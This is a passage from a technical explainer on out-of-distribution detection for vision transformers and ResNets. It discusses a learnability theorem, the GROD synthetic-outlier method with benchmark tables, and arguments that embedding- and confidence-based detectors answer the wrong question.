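Memorisation explains one half of the theorem. If only $m$ different images can exist, a large enough transformer can memorise the training images and reject everything else. With $N$ training images, the expected share of new ID images missing from the training set is at most $m/(eN)$, or about $0.37\,m/N$, which approaches zero as $N$ grows.

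Digital images do meet the condition, since each colour value is one of 256 whole numbers. But the number of possible 224 × 224 colour images has more than 362,000 digits. The memorising detector would need roughly as many training images as there are possible images before this guarantee became useful, so the theorem is of little help with a training set of a million photographs.

Zhou and colleagues also give a bound for transformers of limited size. Let $n$ be the number of possible inputs, not the number of training images, and let $\varepsilon$ be an approximation error that shrinks as the transformer gets wider. The share of data on which detection is learnable is then at least

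$$(1-\varepsilon)^{(K+1)^{n+1}}.$$

With 10 classes, 5 possible inputs and an error of one in a million, the exponent is $11^6 = 1{,}771{,}561$ and the bound is about 0.17. With one more possible input, the bound falls to about 3 in a billion. The exponent grows as fast as the number of ways to label the inputs, so for real images the bound is practically zero for any transformer anyone could build.

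A bound near zero gives no useful guarantee, but it doesn't mean that detection will fail. Zhou and colleagues note that their bound is not the tightest possible, because it rests on a condition that is sufficient but not necessary. The transformers in these theorems also lack layer normalisation, which shapes the embeddings of every ViT discussed so far.

### From the theorem to synthetic outliers

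Ordinary cross-entropy doesn't meet the theorem's condition because it has no "OOD" answer and so sets no cost for rejecting a truck. Zhou and colleagues add that answer and a second loss:

$$L = (1-\gamma)\,L_1 + \gamma\,L_2.$$

$L_1$ is the usual classification loss, and $L_2$ measures only how well the model separates ID from OOD images, treating all the known classes as one. $L_2$ is useful only if the training set includes outliers, because otherwise the model can minimize it by labeling every image ID.

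Their method, GROD, creates these outliers from embeddings instead of images. It finds training embeddings at the outer edges of the whole dataset and of individual classes, then places clusters of artificial embeddings farther out. It uses Mahalanobis distance to discard any that are too close to the embeddings of known images, and fine-tunes the transformer on the real and artificial embeddings together. At test time it scores images with a modified version of ViM, so ordinary ViM is the most useful comparison. Ordinary ViM also had the lowest average FPR95 among the methods tested other than GROD.

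| ID dataset | FPR95, ViM | FPR95, GROD | AUROC, ViM | AUROC, GROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.41% | 3.01% | 98.71% | 99.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.28% | 18.85% | 90.34% | 93.79% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 33.05% | 30.90% | 91.18% | 92.08% |

GROD also raised the AUROC to 85.15% on the handwritten digits that the CIFAR-100 model had handled badly with softmax confidence. But on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, NPOS, an earlier method that also trains on synthetic outliers, did better than GROD, with an AUROC of 86.88% compared with 84.90%. On iNaturalist, GEN, a score that needs only the classifier's output, also did better, with 96.91% compared with GROD's 95.20%. The comparison omits Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, and all the image results come from a DINO transformer.

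A larger $\gamma$ also makes the loss less sensitive to differences between known classes, which can reduce classification accuracy. The outliers are guesses about where the embeddings of unfamiliar images will fall. By design, GROD places no outliers among the monarch embeddings, where a viceroy's embedding may fall.

### Unusual is not the same as unfamiliar

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues more broadly that a classifier can reveal unusual features or an uncertain label, but neither is the same as an image coming from a different distribution. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs does not need to learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane. It may label an aeroplane "dog" with high confidence because the aeroplane shares with dogs the few features the network relies on.

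In one experiment, a ResNet-18 learned to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its embeddings of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. No other distance measure could have done much better, because training had not required the network to learn the features that separate cats from dogs.

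The paper tries to measure how much of a detector's error comes from this kind of overlap. For ResNets and ViTs trained on ImageNet-1k, the researchers trained a linear classifier on embeddings from both the ID and OOD sets, which no real detector could do. They treat this "oracle" classifier's remaining error as unavoidable for any detector based on embeddings. That claim is too strong, because a classifier with curved boundaries might separate the sets better, but the oracle still shows how much easily accessible information the embeddings contain.

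For the ViTs, most of the avoidable error in Mahalanobis distance came from the dilution described earlier, in which uninformative directions outweigh the useful ones. Keeping only the most useful directions for a given OOD set raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average across the models and brought the ViTs close to the oracle. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to solve the same problem using only ID images, but on ViTs with ImageNet-OOD they helped little or made the results worse.

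Uncertainty about the label fails differently as a sign that an image is out of distribution. The paper describes familiar ImageNet photographs that look uncertain because they have several valid labels, as well as unfamiliar images that look certain. Detectors that use the logits did no better than chance on the striped patterns in Textures.

### Why the usual remedies don't remove the problem

The paper tested whether combining the two signals would catch images that one of them misses, by adding a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised softmax score. The sum improved detection for some models on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. An unfamiliar image with the same embedding as a known one also has the same logits, so both signals miss it.

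Training on outliers helps mainly when they resemble those that appear later. One network was trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "OOD". It classified bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines. Training on outliers can also make a model too cautious. A CIFAR-10 network trained to be uncertain about an outlier set lost more than 10 points of accuracy on known classes under changed conditions.

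Bayesian methods measure a model's uncertainty about its own parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as the model sees more in-distribution images, although unknown objects remain just as common. In the paper's test of this approach, detection got worse as the training set grew.

Modelling the density of ID images seems more promising, but it isn't enough either. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

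The best ranking depends on both $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$, but ID images provide information only about $p_{\text{in}}$. The paper illustrates this with two normal distributions of variance 1, one for ID values with mean 0 and one for OOD values with mean 2. Scoring each value by its true ID density gives an AUROC of about 86%. A badly wrong model of the ID data, with its mean far to the left, reaches 92% because it ranks smaller values as more familiar.

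If the OOD values are instead on the other side, with a mean of −2, the accurate model still gets 86%, but the wrong one falls to 8%. Someone who knows where the OOD values will appear can beat the accurate model, but does far worse than chance after a wrong guess. This is the basic reason no single detector can be best for every kind of OOD input.

### How useful is an imperfect proxy?

The best reply to the "wrong questions" argument is that an indirect measurement can still be useful, as a smoke alarm is for detecting fires. If unfamiliar images usually have unusual embeddings, embedding distance will catch many of them. On the best ViT in Bitterwolf and colleagues' comparison, it rejected over 70% of NINCO's images while accepting 95% of the known ones. The "wrong questions" paper says these methods sometimes achieve reasonable benchmark results, but it still describes the approach as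 fundamentally flawed.

To address one part of the dispute, Krumpl and colleagues tested whether detectors merely pick out images that the classifier finds hard. They measured AUROC separately for ID images the classifier had classified correctly and incorrectly, and averaged the results over their ResNet-50 models.

| Detector | Correct ID against OOD | Misclassified ID against OOD | Correct against misclassified ID |
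|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.72% | 67.70% | 84.75% |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.13% | 83.96% | 63.15% |
| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% | 50.03% |

Softmax confidence confuses difficult images with unfamiliar ones. GRAM can't distinguish the classifier's mistakes from its correct answers at all, but it separates both from OOD images equally well. Some detectors therefore measure more than uncertainty about the label, but this doesn't help when known and unknown images have the same features.

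Pretraining also weakens the objection for many transformers. A ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k is much less likely than that ResNet-18 to lack the features that separate dogs from cats. The paper acknowledges that pretraining on many classes generally helps, but its tests of 12 models show the benefit has limits. On ImageNet-OOD, the linear oracle fell more than 5 points of AUROC short of a perfect score even with the largest DINOv2 transformer, and the best practical detector scored well below the oracle.

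Much of that remaining gap came from irrelevant directions in the embedding. An operator who knows what kinds of unfamiliar images to expect could remove some of those directions and get a better detector, but only for those images. When the researchers kept only the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD on a ViT-S/16, detection with Mahalanobis distance improved on that set but got worse on Textures and iNaturalist.
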